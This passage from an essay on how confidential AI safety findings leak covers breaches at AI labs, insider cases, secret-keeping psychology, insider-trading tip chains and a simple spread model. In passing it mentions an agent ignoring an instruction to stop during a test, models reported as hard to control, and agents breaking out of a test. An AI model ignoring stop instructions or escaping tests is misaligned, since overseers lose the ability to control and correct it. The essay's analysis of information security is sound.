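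A breach of an internal discussion forum is damaging because people post half-finished thoughts there. Employees may also explain to colleagues, at length, a design they would never email to a stranger. Everyone on the forum can read these posts, and so can anyone who takes over a member's account. A thread in which engineers argue about why an attack works could be more useful to an attacker than the final report on the safety finding.

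OpenAI told its employees and board about the intrusion in April 2023. It did not tell the public or the FBI because, it said, the intruder had taken no data belonging to users or partners. The whole company knew this embarrassing fact for more than a year before The New York Times reported it in 2024. The case shows that a secret with many holders does not always come out at once. But it is only one case, and nobody can say how many similar secrets got out within a week or never did.

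Outside researchers have since shown how much an intruder can reach through ordinary office software. In October 2026 Cathedral, a start-up founded by former members of a US government cost-cutting body, told Anthropic that it had entered the company's internal systems. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's programme that pays outsiders to report security flaws. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's human researchers had tried for several days and failed. They then used AI agents, which found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours.

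Cathedral says its agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and workplace messages on Slack. Some of those messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Inc. Russia's summary of The Washington Post's report. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems. It said Cathedral had not reached customers' messages or the company's source code or model weights (the numbers that make a trained model work). It also found no sign that anyone else had used the same flaws.

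Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious this was, and both have an interest in the answer. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. It sells cybersecurity, so an alarming report helps promote its business. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for The Washington Post. He considered the discovery serious and thought Anthropic could have handled its outside software better. His view deserves more weight than either company's, but it is only one expert's opinion, and the public has not seen the full findings.

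Anthropic also says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company shut off the access the same day. A quick response limits how much an intruder can take, but it does little to protect a short document, such as a description of an attack method, which an intruder can copy in seconds.

Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) describes a comparable case at OpenAI. In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI started at the company's public developer forum and reached its internal code repository in less than 72 hours. They spent less than $3,000 on AI tools, and OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward. Infobae argues that AI laboratories guard their models closely but handle payroll and chat with the same software as ordinary businesses, and that intruders get in through this everyday side of the company.

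The description fits Cathedral's route better than Hacktron's, which went through a code repository rather than an ordinary office function like payroll. But it identifies a real problem for safety findings, which are handled mostly in everyday office work. Testers write them up in documents, managers discuss them in meetings, and engineers ask about them in chat. A developer can therefore protect its model weights extremely well and still expose what it has learned about the model's dangers.

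### Whether contractors leak more than staff

After the Mythos report, Lindner advised companies to limit access to their most vital systems, particularly since contractors had reportedly got in. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't show that contractors are more likely to leak than employees. Two criminal cases at AI companies involve employees.

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging the company's executive conference room. He had joined its product team in July 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that cameras placed him near the room nearly a dozen times in September, although he was not authorized to use it or join meetings there. These are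 allegations, and the complaint does not specify what he might have wanted to do with any recordings. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

If the charge is true, a count of the people who knew what the executives discussed, or who could look it up, would have missed Alfozan. His building pass gave him access that a list of computer accounts would not show. The same is true of anyone with a pass, including cleaners and visiting contractors.

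In the other case, the accused had permission to use much of what he allegedly took. In 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the data centres where the company trains its AI models. They said he had uploaded more than 500 confidential files over about a year while secretly working for two start-ups in China, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. He had joined Google in 2019, about three years before the alleged thefts began, so long service is weak evidence that a particular employee is safe.

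Two employees in court and one contractor in a news report are not enough to show which group is riskier. A fair comparison divides the leaks from each group by the number of people in it who had access during the same period. Suppose a developer records ten leaks in a year, six by staff and four by contractors. If 3,000 staff and 500 contractors had access, the rates are 2 and 8 leaks per thousand people, and contractors look four times as risky as staff. If the developer then learns that its vendors had let another 3,500 workers see the same material, the contractors' rate falls to 1 per thousand, half the staff rate. A developer that did not know about Surge's spreadsheet could easily undercount contractors in this way.

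Hospital research shows that even careful observation can fail to produce a breach rate. *Confidentiality breaches in clinical practice* analyses 520 breaches that observers recorded in a hospital. In 54.6% of them, someone looked up or disclosed a patient's data improperly, for instance by telling medical staff not involved in the patient's care or people outside the hospital. Poor custody of records accounted for 34.4%, and problems with the building or its facilities for 11%. Public areas such as corridors were the most common setting, with 37.9% of the breaches.

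Physicians made up 51.4% of the people involved in the breaches, nursing staff 20%, residents (doctors in training) 18.8% and administrative staff 1.1%. Without the number of people in each job, these shares don't show how likely a person in that job is to break a confidence. Physicians may have been far more numerous than administrators in the places the observers watched, and they discuss patients all day as part of their work. The figures also have no separate category for contractors.

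The method used to count leaks also affects the result. An observer in a corridor can overhear a careless conversation but will miss a clerk reading a neighbour's record on a screen. *Continuance compliance of privacy policy of electronic medical records* states that most privacy violations in healthcare facilities come from staff who misuse their right to open records. But staff are also most of the people with that right, so this is weak evidence of whether an outsider with the same access would behave better or worse.

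The evidence is even thinner for AI companies. Developers generally do not publish how many people have access to a restricted finding, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate even when they learn of a leak. Developers also keep some incidents quiet, as OpenAI did in 2023. The cases that become public are probably those that led to an arrest, a lawsuit or a call from a journalist.

Detection probably differs between the two groups as well. OpenAI had a team that searched its rooms for surveillance equipment, and the company could check its own cameras and withdraw an employee's access in stages. A vendor's employees may work from home on their own computers, where the developer cannot see what they copy. Better surveillance of staff would make the records overstate their share of leaks. Records can also mislead because they identify the pass or password, not the person who used it. Prosecutors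 say that Ding had a colleague scan his pass three times so that he would appear to be at the office.

Contractors could be either more or less likely to leak than a developer's own staff. A contractor may move between competing clients and feel less loyalty to any of them. But a contractor often sees only a small part of the work, and a firm that depends on confidential contracts can lose its business over one careless employee. Mercor lost work from Meta after a breach, which suggests that the penalty can be severe, although nobody has blamed that breach on disloyal employees. A developer can't tell from this which effect is larger, so it has no good basis for assuming that a contractor's engineer is more likely to talk than one of its own.

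The number of systems a contractor adds is easier to establish. In the example, the developer told two engineers at the testing firm, which also gave ten of their colleagues and three more suppliers access to the information. If it had instead asked a sixth tester from its own safety department, one more person would have known the secret, but nobody would have gained access, because she could already open the folder. Even if the contractor's engineers are as discreet as she is, hiring their firm gives an intruder more systems to attack, unless the developer makes them work on its own systems and keep no copies elsewhere.

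## What confidants do with the secrets they are told

A developer can count the accounts and suppliers that a new holder brings, but it can't observe her decision about whether to tell a friend about the weakness. Psychologists have studied that kind of decision, mostly with personal secrets such as affairs, thefts and drug use. Their results give a first idea of how often and why people pass on secrets, though an engineer who has signed a contract may behave quite differently from someone whose friend has confessed to an affair.

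*The experience of secrecy* (Slepian, Chun and Mason, 2017) defines secrecy as an intention to conceal information from one or more people. On this definition, a person has a secret as soon as she decides to hold something back, even if nobody ever asks. The tester who plans to say nothing about the weakness has a secret. The IT administrator who could open her report but never has is a holder, but he doesn't have a secret. An assistant who reads the report without noticing that it is confidential doesn't have one either, because she doesn't intend to conceal anything. She may mention it at dinner without feeling that she has done anything wrong.

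*Morality, Punishment, and Revealing Other People's Secrets* (Salerno and Slepian, 2022) cites research showing that about 60% of the secrets people keep are known to at least one other person. *Revealing secrets* (Nguyen and Slepian, 2022) cites the same research but gives the figure as two thirds. The other person is often a confidant, someone who hears a secret from a teller who expects them to keep it. If the confidant tells someone else, that is an onward disclosure.

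### How often confidants tell

Most of Salerno and Slepian's nine studies are about imagined secrets or secrets in the news, but the last two are about real ones. For Study 7, they recruited 150 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and showed them a list of twenty behaviours, including theft, infidelity, drug use and lying to get a job. Participants marked each behaviour that someone they knew had secretly done and said whether they had revealed it to anyone. In total, they had learned 2,064 secrets and revealed 620, or 30%.

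They may have learned some of those secrets by accident or through gossip, which creates less of a duty to keep quiet. Study 8 asked 152 people from a second online panel only about secrets that the person concerned had told them directly. They had revealed 475 of these 1,843 secrets (26%). The small gap between the two panels suggests a secret is only a little safer with someone who was told it directly, although the panels may have differed in other ways.

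The participants answered yes or no, so telling a husband counted the same as telling the whole office. They gave one answer for each behaviour, even if three of their friends had stolen something. They also didn't say how long they had known a secret, so turning the 26% into a yearly risk requires an assumption about time. If every confidant had known the secret for five years, with the same chance of telling each year, the yearly risk would be about 6%. If they had known it for ten years, it would be about 3%.

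Salerno and Slepian think people are unlikely to remember learning a secret but forget whether they passed it on. But some may not have wanted to admit passing a secret on, so the true rates could be higher.

### From moral outrage to punishment

Salerno and Slepian mainly wanted to know why people reveal others' secrets. They propose that a confidant who considers the secret act wrong feels moral outrage, which they describe as a combination of anger and disgust. The outrage makes her want the person punished, and she can punish them herself by exposing the secret. People keep their own misdeeds quiet to avoid punishment, and may wrongly expect their confidants to protect them from it.

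In the first study, 141 people imagined that a friend at work had told them a secret, expressed remorse and asked them to tell nobody, so that the friend's spouse wouldn't find out. Without revealing the secret, the researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that they would consider it morally wrong, and told the others that it was significant but not something they would consider wrong. Of those with the immoral secret, 33.8% said they would tell at least one person, compared with 14.3% of those with the neutral one.

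The difference is large, but it may have little to do with punishment. Support for revealing the secret as a punishment was low and about the same in both groups. Salerno and Slepian attribute this to the lack of detail, since it is hard to want to punish an act without knowing what it was. In the story, the participant was also the spouse's friend, so some participants may have wanted to warn the spouse.

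Two further studies used real events. One group read about the hackers who published the names of users of Ashley Madison, a dating website for people looking for affairs. Another group read about a man who hacked Britain's largest abortion provider. He never published the patients' records, but the researchers changed the article to say that he had. In both groups, people who thought the secret behaviour was more wrong felt more outrage and were more willing to call the exposure a fitting punishment. On a scale from 1 to 6, average support for the exposure was 3.37 for the affairs and 1.78 for the abortions.

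Later experiments varied the facts of the secret. In one, participants read about a woman who had either stolen a piece of jewellery or taken it by accident because her child had put it in her jacket pocket. Across twenty such stories, the deliberate versions provoked more outrage. Support for exposure as a punishment averaged 2.55 for accidental acts and 3.20 for deliberate ones on the same scale, both below the midpoint of 3.5.

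Another experiment varied whether the person had already been punished for the act. For example, a coworker who had used drugs at work had either missed a big promotion because of it or gotten away with a warning. When the person had already been punished, the odds that a participant would tell someone were less than half as high. This is the best evidence that people reveal secrets to punish, because the act was the same in both versions.

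Salerno and Slepian also compared imagined secrets with the same facts told openly. Participants said they would pass on 41% of the secrets and 55% of the facts that the person didn't mind others knowing. A wish to punish predicted whether they would reveal a secret, while interest and gossip value predicted whether they would repeat an open fact. Making clear that something is secret therefore seems to help, but only modestly. The 41% is well above the 26% for real secrets in Study 8. Although the imagined secrets covered only seven kinds of behaviour, the gap is a reason not to treat answers about them as real disclosure rates.

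The theory fits real secrets less well. The table lists seven of the twenty behaviours, with Study 8 participants' average rating of how wrong each one was.

| Secret | How wrong, from 1 to 10 | Share revealed, however learned (Study 7) | Share revealed, told directly (Study 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual infidelity | 8.6 | 31% | 30% |
| Hurting another person | 8.6 | 40% | 32% |
| Theft | 8.1 | 37% | 26% |
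| Cheating at work or school | 6.7 | 28% | 18% |
| Physical self-harm | 6.3 | 40% | 30% |
| Romantic desire while single | 1.6 | 25% | 30% |
| Mental health problems | 1.5 | 28% | 18% |

In Study 7, each extra point on the wrongness scale raised the odds of revealing the secret by about 9%, but in Study 8 wrongness made no significant difference overall. People who had heard directly about an affair were no more likely to reveal it than people who had heard about a single friend's crush.

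Salerno and Slepian suggest that two effects cancelled out. Outrage pushes a confidant to tell, but a serious secret also makes her want to protect the person who confided in her. When they separated the two effects statistically, they still found that outrage was linked to a wish to punish, which was linked to telling. But they measured outrage rather than provoking it, and they accept that their data can't prove it caused anyone to tell. They also asked about morality after participants had kept or revealed the secrets, when those who had exposed a friend already had a reason to decide that the friend deserved it.

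Some confidants probably reveal secrets for kinder reasons. Salerno and Slepian note that those who revealed another person's self-harm may have been trying to get help, and that others may have wanted to prevent harm to a third person.

### The strain of keeping someone else's secret

Keeping someone else's secret can be a burden even for a confidant who tells no one. People keep an average of almost 17 secrets for others at any one time, according to Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's online magazine, in an article about Slepian and Greenaway's research. Their 2018 paper, *The benefits and burdens of keeping others' secrets*, reports three studies with more than 600 participants. The closer participants were to the person who had confided in them, the more their minds wandered to the secret, which went with feeling more intimacy but also more burden.

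Slepian and Greenaway also found that a secret burdened a confidant more when it overlapped with her own social circle, because she had to conceal it more often. A safety researcher whose friends work for other AI developers or outside evaluators has to hide a finding from the people who would be most interested in it.

Nguyen and Slepian say it is unclear whether people heavily burdened by a secret talk more, and whether asking a confidant for secrecy works. They report that confidants are more likely to tell someone they feel close to, and are more discreet when they are satisfied with their relationship with the person who confided in them. A holder who talks is therefore probably more likely to tell a partner or close friend than a stranger.

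Confidants also keep secrets to protect their own reputations. Hart and colleagues asked 200 people about secrets they knew about others, which ranged from infidelity to crime, according to George Mason University's *Know a secret you’re burning to share?* (2024). The participants had usually kept quiet, apparently less from moral obligation than from fear that others would think badly of them for telling. In a second survey, 200 other people judged an imaginary employee who knew that a colleague was leaving work early without permission. They considered him more moral and honest if he told the manager than if he said nothing. But he may lose friends by telling. Nguyen and Slepian describe research in which revealing an unethical secret had opposite effects on how moral and how likeable a confidant seemed, because observers value both honesty and loyalty.

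Fear of judgement protects a secret only if the people whose opinion the holder values disapprove of telling. An engineer whose colleagues would call her a traitor has a reason to stay silent. But if most of her friends believe AI companies hide too much, she may win their respect by talking.

### Secrets that belong to an employer

In *Secrets at work*, Slepian, Anicich and Halevy (2024) studied the secrets people keep for their employers. They define an organisational secret as one about a workplace practice or activity that an employee has to keep from outsiders, other employees or both. According to Columbia Business School, 93% of workers in their surveys said they had at some point had to keep a significant organisational secret.

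An employee has to keep such a secret because her employer requires it. If she reveals it, she can lose her job or face prosecution, while a friend who gossips mainly risks the friendship. Harrison (2024), in an article for Stanford's business school, adds that some employees have to keep secrets from their own teammates.

Slepian and colleagues ran seven studies with 12,211 participants and found that workplace secrecy makes employees feel isolated but also gives them a sense of status. The isolation goes with more stress, and the sense of status goes with finding their work more meaningful. In one experiment, 460 full-time employees recalled either a secret they were keeping for their employer or one that a coworker had told them. The employers' secrets left them feeling more isolated and stressed than the coworkers' secrets did, but also higher in status and with a greater sense of meaning.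 They felt most isolated when they had to hide the secret from some of their colleagues as well as from outsiders.

The effects look much smaller in a survey of more than 8,000 US federal employees. About 35% had access to national security secrets or said their agency had asked them to sign a nondisclosure agreement in the past two years. On five-point scales, these employees scored about 0.06 points higher for stress and 0.13 points higher for meaning than the rest. Secrecy had no consistent overall effect on job satisfaction. Such a small difference in stress is unlikely to drive many people to leak. But an average can hide a few people in real distress, and the survey didn't separate employees with routine secrets from those whose secrets troubled them.

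Halevy suggests that employers talk less about the penalties for betraying a secret and more about why keeping it matters, and that they give teams who share professional secrets time to get to know each other. This might make secrecy easier to bear, but *Secrets at work* doesn't show whether these changes would prevent leaks, because it covers how employees felt about their secrets, not whether they kept them. A developer would most like to know how often people under contract pass on what they know, but neither the research on personal secrets nor these workplace studies provide that rate.

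### Whether AI employees behave like friends

If 26% of the twenty-one holders in the example told someone about the weakness, that would be five or six people. The real number is probably lower, because a developer can check holders' backgrounds and make them sign contracts, and holders could lose their careers over a leak. Someone who passes on news of a friend's affair faces none of this.

These studies can't show how much penalties and vetting would lower the number. Penalties deter people who expect to get caught, so they should work well against an engineer who would have to copy a file from a company laptop, but much less well against one who tells her husband over dinner. Vetting may also help less than it seems to, because people already choose their confidants carefully. A developer picks its testers mainly for their skill at finding weaknesses, and skilled testers may not be discreet.

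A personal secret is also easier to repeat than a technical one. Anyone can pass on news of an affair in a sentence. A director who has heard about the weakness could tell a friend that it exists, which can be dangerous in itself, but he probably couldn't explain the attack.

Outrage is likely to work differently too. When someone confides an affair, the affair itself may outrage the listener. But a weakness in a model is nobody's misdeed, and the testers may be proud of having found it. They are more likely to be outraged by what the company does next, for example if the executives release the model anyway and tell customers that it is safe. A tester who wants to punish the company only has to reveal that decision, not the steps of the attack.

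So if outrage does cause leaks at AI companies, most of those leaks should embarrass the company rather than help an attacker, and some may even benefit the public. But a leak meant to embarrass the company could also help an attacker, because the best proof that the executives knew about the danger may be the report that describes the attack.

Safety staff may be especially prone to this kind of outrage. In one of their experiments, Salerno and Slepian asked some participants to judge how wrong each act was before deciding whether exposing it would be acceptable, while others decided first. Outrage predicted support for exposure more strongly among those who judged wrongness first. Testers and evaluators may resemble that group, because their job is to ask whether a model could hurt people. They may also disagree about whether a particular release is reckless, in which case one would be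 tempted to reveal a secret and another would not.

The people who told Axios in November 2026 about models that were hard to control revealed the kind of information that outraged people would be expected to reveal. But their motives are not public, and people also disclose secrets without being outraged. The Samsung employees who put confidential data into ChatGPT wanted help with their work, and Leopold Aschenbrenner says he shared his document with outside researchers to get feedback. The psychology of betrayal does little to explain disclosures by employees who don't think they are betraying anyone.

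An employee's motive may also affect whom she tells. If she wants revenge, she needs an audience that will think worse of the company, such as a newspaper's readers. If she wants to protect the public, she needs someone who can stop the release, perhaps a board member or the state attorney general. The yes-or-no question in Study 8 doesn't separate these motives, so a participant who told a doctor about a friend's self-harm would count towards the 26%, just like one who told the story at a party. In a company, some disclosures made to prevent harm would be authorised, so the 26% would overstate leaks even if employees talked as often as friends do.

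Salerno and Slepian advise people to confide in someone whose moral views match their own. A developer that took this advice literally would show its safety findings only to employees who were unlikely to object to its decisions. That might prevent some leaks, but it would also exclude the people most likely to notice a bad decision and argue against it.

The experiment with acts that had already been punished suggests a better approach, which is to let employees see the company repair a weakness, delay a release or admit a mistake. If people are less inclined to tell once someone has dealt with the wrong, employees may then leak less. Salerno and Slepian also suggest, but haven't tested, that people might reveal fewer immoral secrets if they had another way to punish the wrongdoer. A reporting channel with the power to stop a release could serve that purpose, but only if employees see it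 lead to action. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring were told that the release schedule required quick testing, which probably didn't reassure them.

The holders also need to hear what happened. In the example, the five testers will know whether engineers have started on a repair, because they have to test it. The contractor's two engineers may send in their results and hear nothing more. If they assume that the developer ignored the danger, they have a reason to talk. A short message about the repair might remove that reason.

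## How far a secret travels from one person to the next

Suppose one of the contractor's engineers tells her husband that a new AI model has a weakness nobody can fix. He mentions it to a colleague, who mentions it to her brother. The developer's contract applies only to the first of these three disclosures.

The engineer's husband has promised the developer nothing, and the company can't fire him. If he keeps quiet, it is for his wife's sake. He may not know that the information is restricted, because she may have shared it as a story about a bad week at work. He also doesn't know how an attacker could use the weakness, so he can't judge which details are safe to repeat. His colleague has never met the engineer and has little reason to worry about getting her into trouble.

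### Telling someone closer

Nguyen and Slepian describe a confidant's decision as a possible trade-off between loyalty to the person who confided and closeness to the person who might hear the secret next. In Duke Magazine's *Why we tell*, the behavioural economist Dan Ariely explains the desire for closeness in terms of status. If B tells C something that A asked him to keep quiet, he shows C that C matters more to him than A does. Ariely offers no data, but his account fits the finding that confidants are more likely to tell people they feel close to.

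Engineers usually feel closer to the person they might tell than to the developer whose secret it is. Few feel closer to an employer than to a spouse, and a contractor's engineer may never have met anyone at the developer.

The same reasoning suggests that some chains should stop early. The husband is probably closer to his wife than to his colleague, so if she asks him to keep the secret, his loyalty to her should make him less likely to tell the colleague. But if she doesn't tell him it is a secret, he has no conflict of loyalty and may repeat it to anyone.

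### Stories that listeners repeat

People often repeat what they hear, even when they hear it from someone close to them. *The Social Sharing of Emotion* (Rimé and Zech, 2001) reviews research showing that 80% to 95% of people who have an emotional experience tell someone about it, usually starting on the same day. They nearly always tell a partner, relative or friend, who may then tell others.

In two studies published in 1997, Christophe and Rimé tested whether people repeat the emotional experiences that others share with them. In the first, students recalled an occasion when someone had told them about such an experience, and said whether they had later told anyone else. The listener was close to the teller in 85% of cases, yet 66% of the listeners had repeated the story to at least one person, and 53% had done so at least twice.

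In the second study, participants recalled hearing about an event similar to those on one of three lists, of mild, moderate or intense events. 78% had repeated what they heard, and those who had heard about an intense event had done so more often. According to Rimé and Zech, Christophe found that people who hear such a story second-hand usually repeat it too.

These rates are far above the 26% for secrets that people had heard directly from the person concerned. One likely reason is that many of the stories were not secrets. Nguyen and Slepian warn against applying research on ordinary disclosure to secrets, because someone who confides a secret expects the listener to keep it. The participants also chose which occasion to recall, and may have more easily remembered stories they had repeated.

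The engineer, who knows the weakness is restricted, is like the people who were told secrets in confidence. Her husband may be more like the students, especially if she never told him it was a secret. But Salerno and Slepian found only a modest gap between people's willingness to repeat secrets and open facts, so the risk may not rise much when someone doesn't know the information is secret.

How far a secret travels should also depend on the kind of finding. A story about AI agents breaking out of a test is more gripping than an account of a filter that fails on certain requests. If people repeat gripping stories more often, news of an incident should spread further by word of mouth than news of an ordinary weakness.

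*Motives for Secondary Social Sharing of Emotions* reports a study in which 256 participants each recalled an occasion when they had passed on someone else's emotional story. Of these participants, 70% had retold the story soon after hearing it, several times and to several people. The researchers asked only about stories that participants had retold, so the 70% doesn't measure how often secrets leak. When retelling the story, participants also revealed who had told it to them. If people do the same with a safety finding, the developer may trace the gossip back to the engineer, but her name will also make the story more believable.

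Rimé and Zech estimate that 50 to 60 members of a community would hear about one person's intense experience within hours. They calculated this figure rather than measuring it in a real community. For example, if the person told four others, each of them told three more, and each of those told three more, 52 people would hear. But friends tend to know each other, and if several of them told the same people, the total would be much smaller.

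### A simple model of a chain

A simple model makes the effect of retelling easier to see. Let *m* be the average number of new people each holder tells. If *n* people hold the secret at first, they tell *nm* others, who tell *nm*² more, and so on. As long as *m* is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and the expected number of holders is

*n* + *nm* + *nm*² + … = *n*/(1 − *m*).

The table applies the formula to ten first holders and shows how many an eleventh would add, counting that person.

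| New people told per holder (*m*) | Expected holders, starting from ten | Expected holders added by an eleventh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 14.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 10 |

Small changes in *m* matter most when it is close to 1. An increase from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 50 expected holders, while an increase from 0.1 to 0.3 adds about three. If *m* is 1 or more, the expected total has no finite limit. In a real community, the secret would stop spreading once no one new was left to tell or people lost interest.

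The actual total can differ widely from the average. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of telling three people and otherwise tells nobody, so that *m* is 0.3. If ten holders decide independently, there is about a 35% chance that none of them talks. The expected total of 14 averages those cases with others in which dozens of people find out.

The value of *m* depends on both the share of holders who tell a secret and the number of new people each of them tells. If 26% of holders tell, *m* is 0.26 when each tells one new person and 1.04 when each tells four. In Christophe and Rimé's first study, 13% of the students repeated their stories once and 53% did so at least twice, which gives an average of at least 1.19 retellings per student. If each retelling reached someone new, *m* was above 1, but it could have been lower if students told the same friend twice or told people who had already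 heard.

The model assumes that listeners don't overlap. If a tester tells two friends and one of them already knows, only the other counts towards *m*. As more people learn a secret, fewer are left to tell, so *m* should fall. The model also assumes that *m* is the same at every link, that new listeners never run out, and that the secret has unlimited time to spread.

The assumption that all holders pass the secret on at the same rate is particularly doubtful, because the first holders signed contracts and the later ones didn't. Suppose each of the *n* first holders tells *a* new people on average and everyone after that tells *b*. The expected number of people who know the secret is then *n* + *na*/(1 − *b*). With ten first holders, *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.6, it is 12.5. If *b* rises to 0.9 and *a* stays the same, it rises to 20.

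A developer has little influence over *b*, but it can lower *a* with training, penalties or better ways to raise concerns. Halving *a* halves the expected number of unauthorised people at every later link, as long as *b* is below 1. If *b* is 1 or more, even one careless conversation could spread the secret very widely.

### Insider tips followed from person to person

The best record of real chains comes from illegal insider trading, in which people use or pass on confidential news about a company, such as a planned takeover, to profit before it becomes public. Ahern (2017), in *Information networks*, reconstructed 183 networks from cases filed by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Department of Justice from December 2008 through 2013. He read 335 legal documents and recorded by hand who told whom, when they spoke, how they knew each other and what they traded. Accomplices were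 unnamed in many Justice Department documents, so he identified them by comparing cases or checking press reports. He used public records to fill in ages, jobs and relatives.

The networks contained 622 people and 1,139 tips. One chain began in March 2007, when a credit analyst at the bank UBS learned that another company would buy the software firm Kronos. He told a friend, who told his roommate's cousin the same day. She told four people. One of them told a friend, who told several others, one of whom told a long-time friend. The news crossed six links before the announcement on 23 March, and by then the group had made $2.9 million.

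Most tips travelled between people who already knew each other well. Of the 461 pairs of tipper and recipient that Ahern found, 23% were relatives, 35% were friends and 35% had a business relationship, with some pairs in more than one group. Only three pairs were mere acquaintances. The documents mentioned no social tie for 21% of pairs, but many of these involved firms that connect investors with paid experts. Payment can therefore give a holder a reason to tell someone she doesn't know.

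Ahern used public records to list other relatives and associates the tippers could have told. Tippers were more likely to tip people of their own sex and a similar age. They were less likely to tip their wives than associates outside the family. But a wife who heard the news and never traded on it might not appear in any court document, so husbands may have told their wives more often than the data show.

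The ties became less personal along the chain. At the first link, 42.4% of pairs were friends, 24.6% were relatives and 28.4% had business ties. From the fourth link on, those shares were 18.6%, 11.9% and 66.1%. Professional investors became the majority of recipients only after three links on average. A developer's secret might similarly reach a competitor through someone its employees have never met.

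People later in the chain also passed tips on faster. Original sources waited 12.1 days on average, people at the third link waited 5 days, and those at the fourth or later waited less than half a day. If safety findings spread at a similar pace, fixing a weakness within a week would prevent some of the harm. But despite the 12.1-day average, almost half of the original sources who told someone did so on the day they learned the news.

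Ahern's figures also allow a rough estimate of *m*. Of the 622 people, 401 received a tip from someone else in the data, so each person brought in about 0.64 new people on average. An *m* below 1 fits the small size of most networks. In 59 of the 183 networks, the original source told nobody, and another 60 had only two members. The largest had 64.

Ahern could see only the networks that the authorities had caught. He expects large networks to be over-represented because they produce more unusual trading and have more members who might give them away. Regulators also look for big profits and repeated trades. These biases push 0.64 above the true figure for insider trading in general. Ahern also misses people who heard a tip and did nothing with it, which pushes the figure down, and nobody knows which error is larger.

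The facts of the cases are probably reliable. Ahern notes that the Justice Department won 85 insider trading cases and lost one between 2009 and 2014, and that defendants in civil cases usually dispute the law rather than the facts. In 2014, for example, an appeals court overturned the convictions of two traders who had stressed how many links separated them from the original source.

Applying the insider-trading estimate to AI companies is riskier because the incentives differ. Insiders have a financial reason to pass on stock tips, often to please a boss or relative, while most people who hear about a weakness can't make money from it. But people who receive stock tips also have reasons to limit their spread, since trading on a tip risks prosecution and a tip loses value as more people act on it. Neither reason applies to the engineer's husband when he hears about a weakness.

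### Rivals two links away

Someone who knows how gossip travels may tell fewer people. *Information-Sharing and Privacy in Social Networks* (Kleinberg and Ligett, 2010) models a community in which each person chooses whom to talk to. In the model, anything one person tells another eventually reaches everyone connected to them, however many links away. Each person gains when friends learn personal information about them, but suffers an unlimited loss if it reaches an enemy.

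In this simple version, the community can always settle into an arrangement that no two people both want to change. The community splits into separate groups, with no two enemies in the same group. Two people who like each other may stop talking because each has a friend the other can't trust.

The arrangement can become unstable when some friendships matter more than others. In one of Kleinberg and Ligett's examples, Anna has a strong tie to Bob, and Claire has a strong tie to Daniel. Bob and Daniel are enemies, and all other ties are weak. Suppose a strong tie is worth 4 points and a weak one is worth 1. While Anna is connected only to Bob, she gets 4 points. If she starts talking to Claire, she becomes connected to all three others and gets 6. Claire gains just as much, but Bob's information now reaches Daniel. Bob can protect himself by cutting off Anna, but she can win him back by dropping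 Claire, and then she again has a reason to talk to Claire.

The example resembles two rival developers that each rely on a different outside evaluator. The evaluators learn more by sharing information with each other, while the developers bear the risk that a secret will reach a competitor. Either developer could then decide to tell its evaluator less, even if the evaluator has never leaked anything.

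The model exaggerates this danger because everyone in a group learns everything in it. Kleinberg and Ligett suggest that future models could let information fade, perhaps because people sometimes forget it before passing it on. In the chain model, forgetting would lower *m*. Kleinberg and Ligett also assume that people know roughly who talks to whom, but a developer may know almost nothing about its contractors' friends.

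*Privacy-constrained network formation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi Kakhaki and colleagues) finds that concern for privacy leads people to form tight clusters. If A is friends with B, and B is friends with C, A's information is likely to reach C anyway, so A gives up little extra privacy by befriending C. Within a cluster, many retellings reach people who already know the secret, so fewer people learn it overall. But if the cluster includes safety researchers at competing companies, the secret can reach a competitor before it stops spreading.

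### What survives retelling

A secret often loses detail as people repeat it. An engineer may know the exact steps of an attack, but her husband may remember only that the weakness has something to do with biology and that nobody can fix it. A colleague he tells may remember little more than the developer's name. Information that an attacker needs in full, such as a long sequence of prompts, is unlikely to remain complete after three conversations.

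A short fact can survive many retellings. The news about Kronos was still good enough to trade on after passing through six links. Across all of Ahern's networks, average returns fell from 46% for the first recipient to 23% for people at the fourth link or later. By then, share prices had begun to reflect the news, and later traders relied less on options, which can magnify gains. Ahern doesn't attribute the drop to garbled tips. He also found no significant relationship between a trader's place in the chain and how much their trades moved the price.

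Some AI secrets are short enough to survive retelling. A competitor may benefit from hearing that a new training method works, even if nobody in the chain can explain how. What Bostrom calls idea hazards also survive retelling, because they need no details to be dangerous.

A secret also loses no detail when people forward it as a file. The answers to a secret test are almost useless when passed on by word of mouth, but the tenth person to receive a copied answer sheet gets the same answers as the first. The engineer's conversation with her husband is therefore much less dangerous than emailing him the report would be, even if neither ever reaches anyone else.

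An embarrassing leak can get worse as people distort it. If an agent ignored one instruction to stop during a test, people may end up claiming that the company can't switch its model off. The company may then have to reveal the real result to correct the rumour. A listener who forgets the details may also forget that the information was secret.

An owner can remove detail on purpose. *Diffusing Private Data over Networks* (2015) describes a scheme that gives close friends a nearly exact version of private data and more distant people versions with more random error. It measures privacy loss with a number, ε, where a larger value means less privacy. If people pool their copies, the combined ε can be as high as the sum of the individual values. For example, five copies with an ε of 0.2 each might together protect the data only as well as a single copy with an ε of 1.

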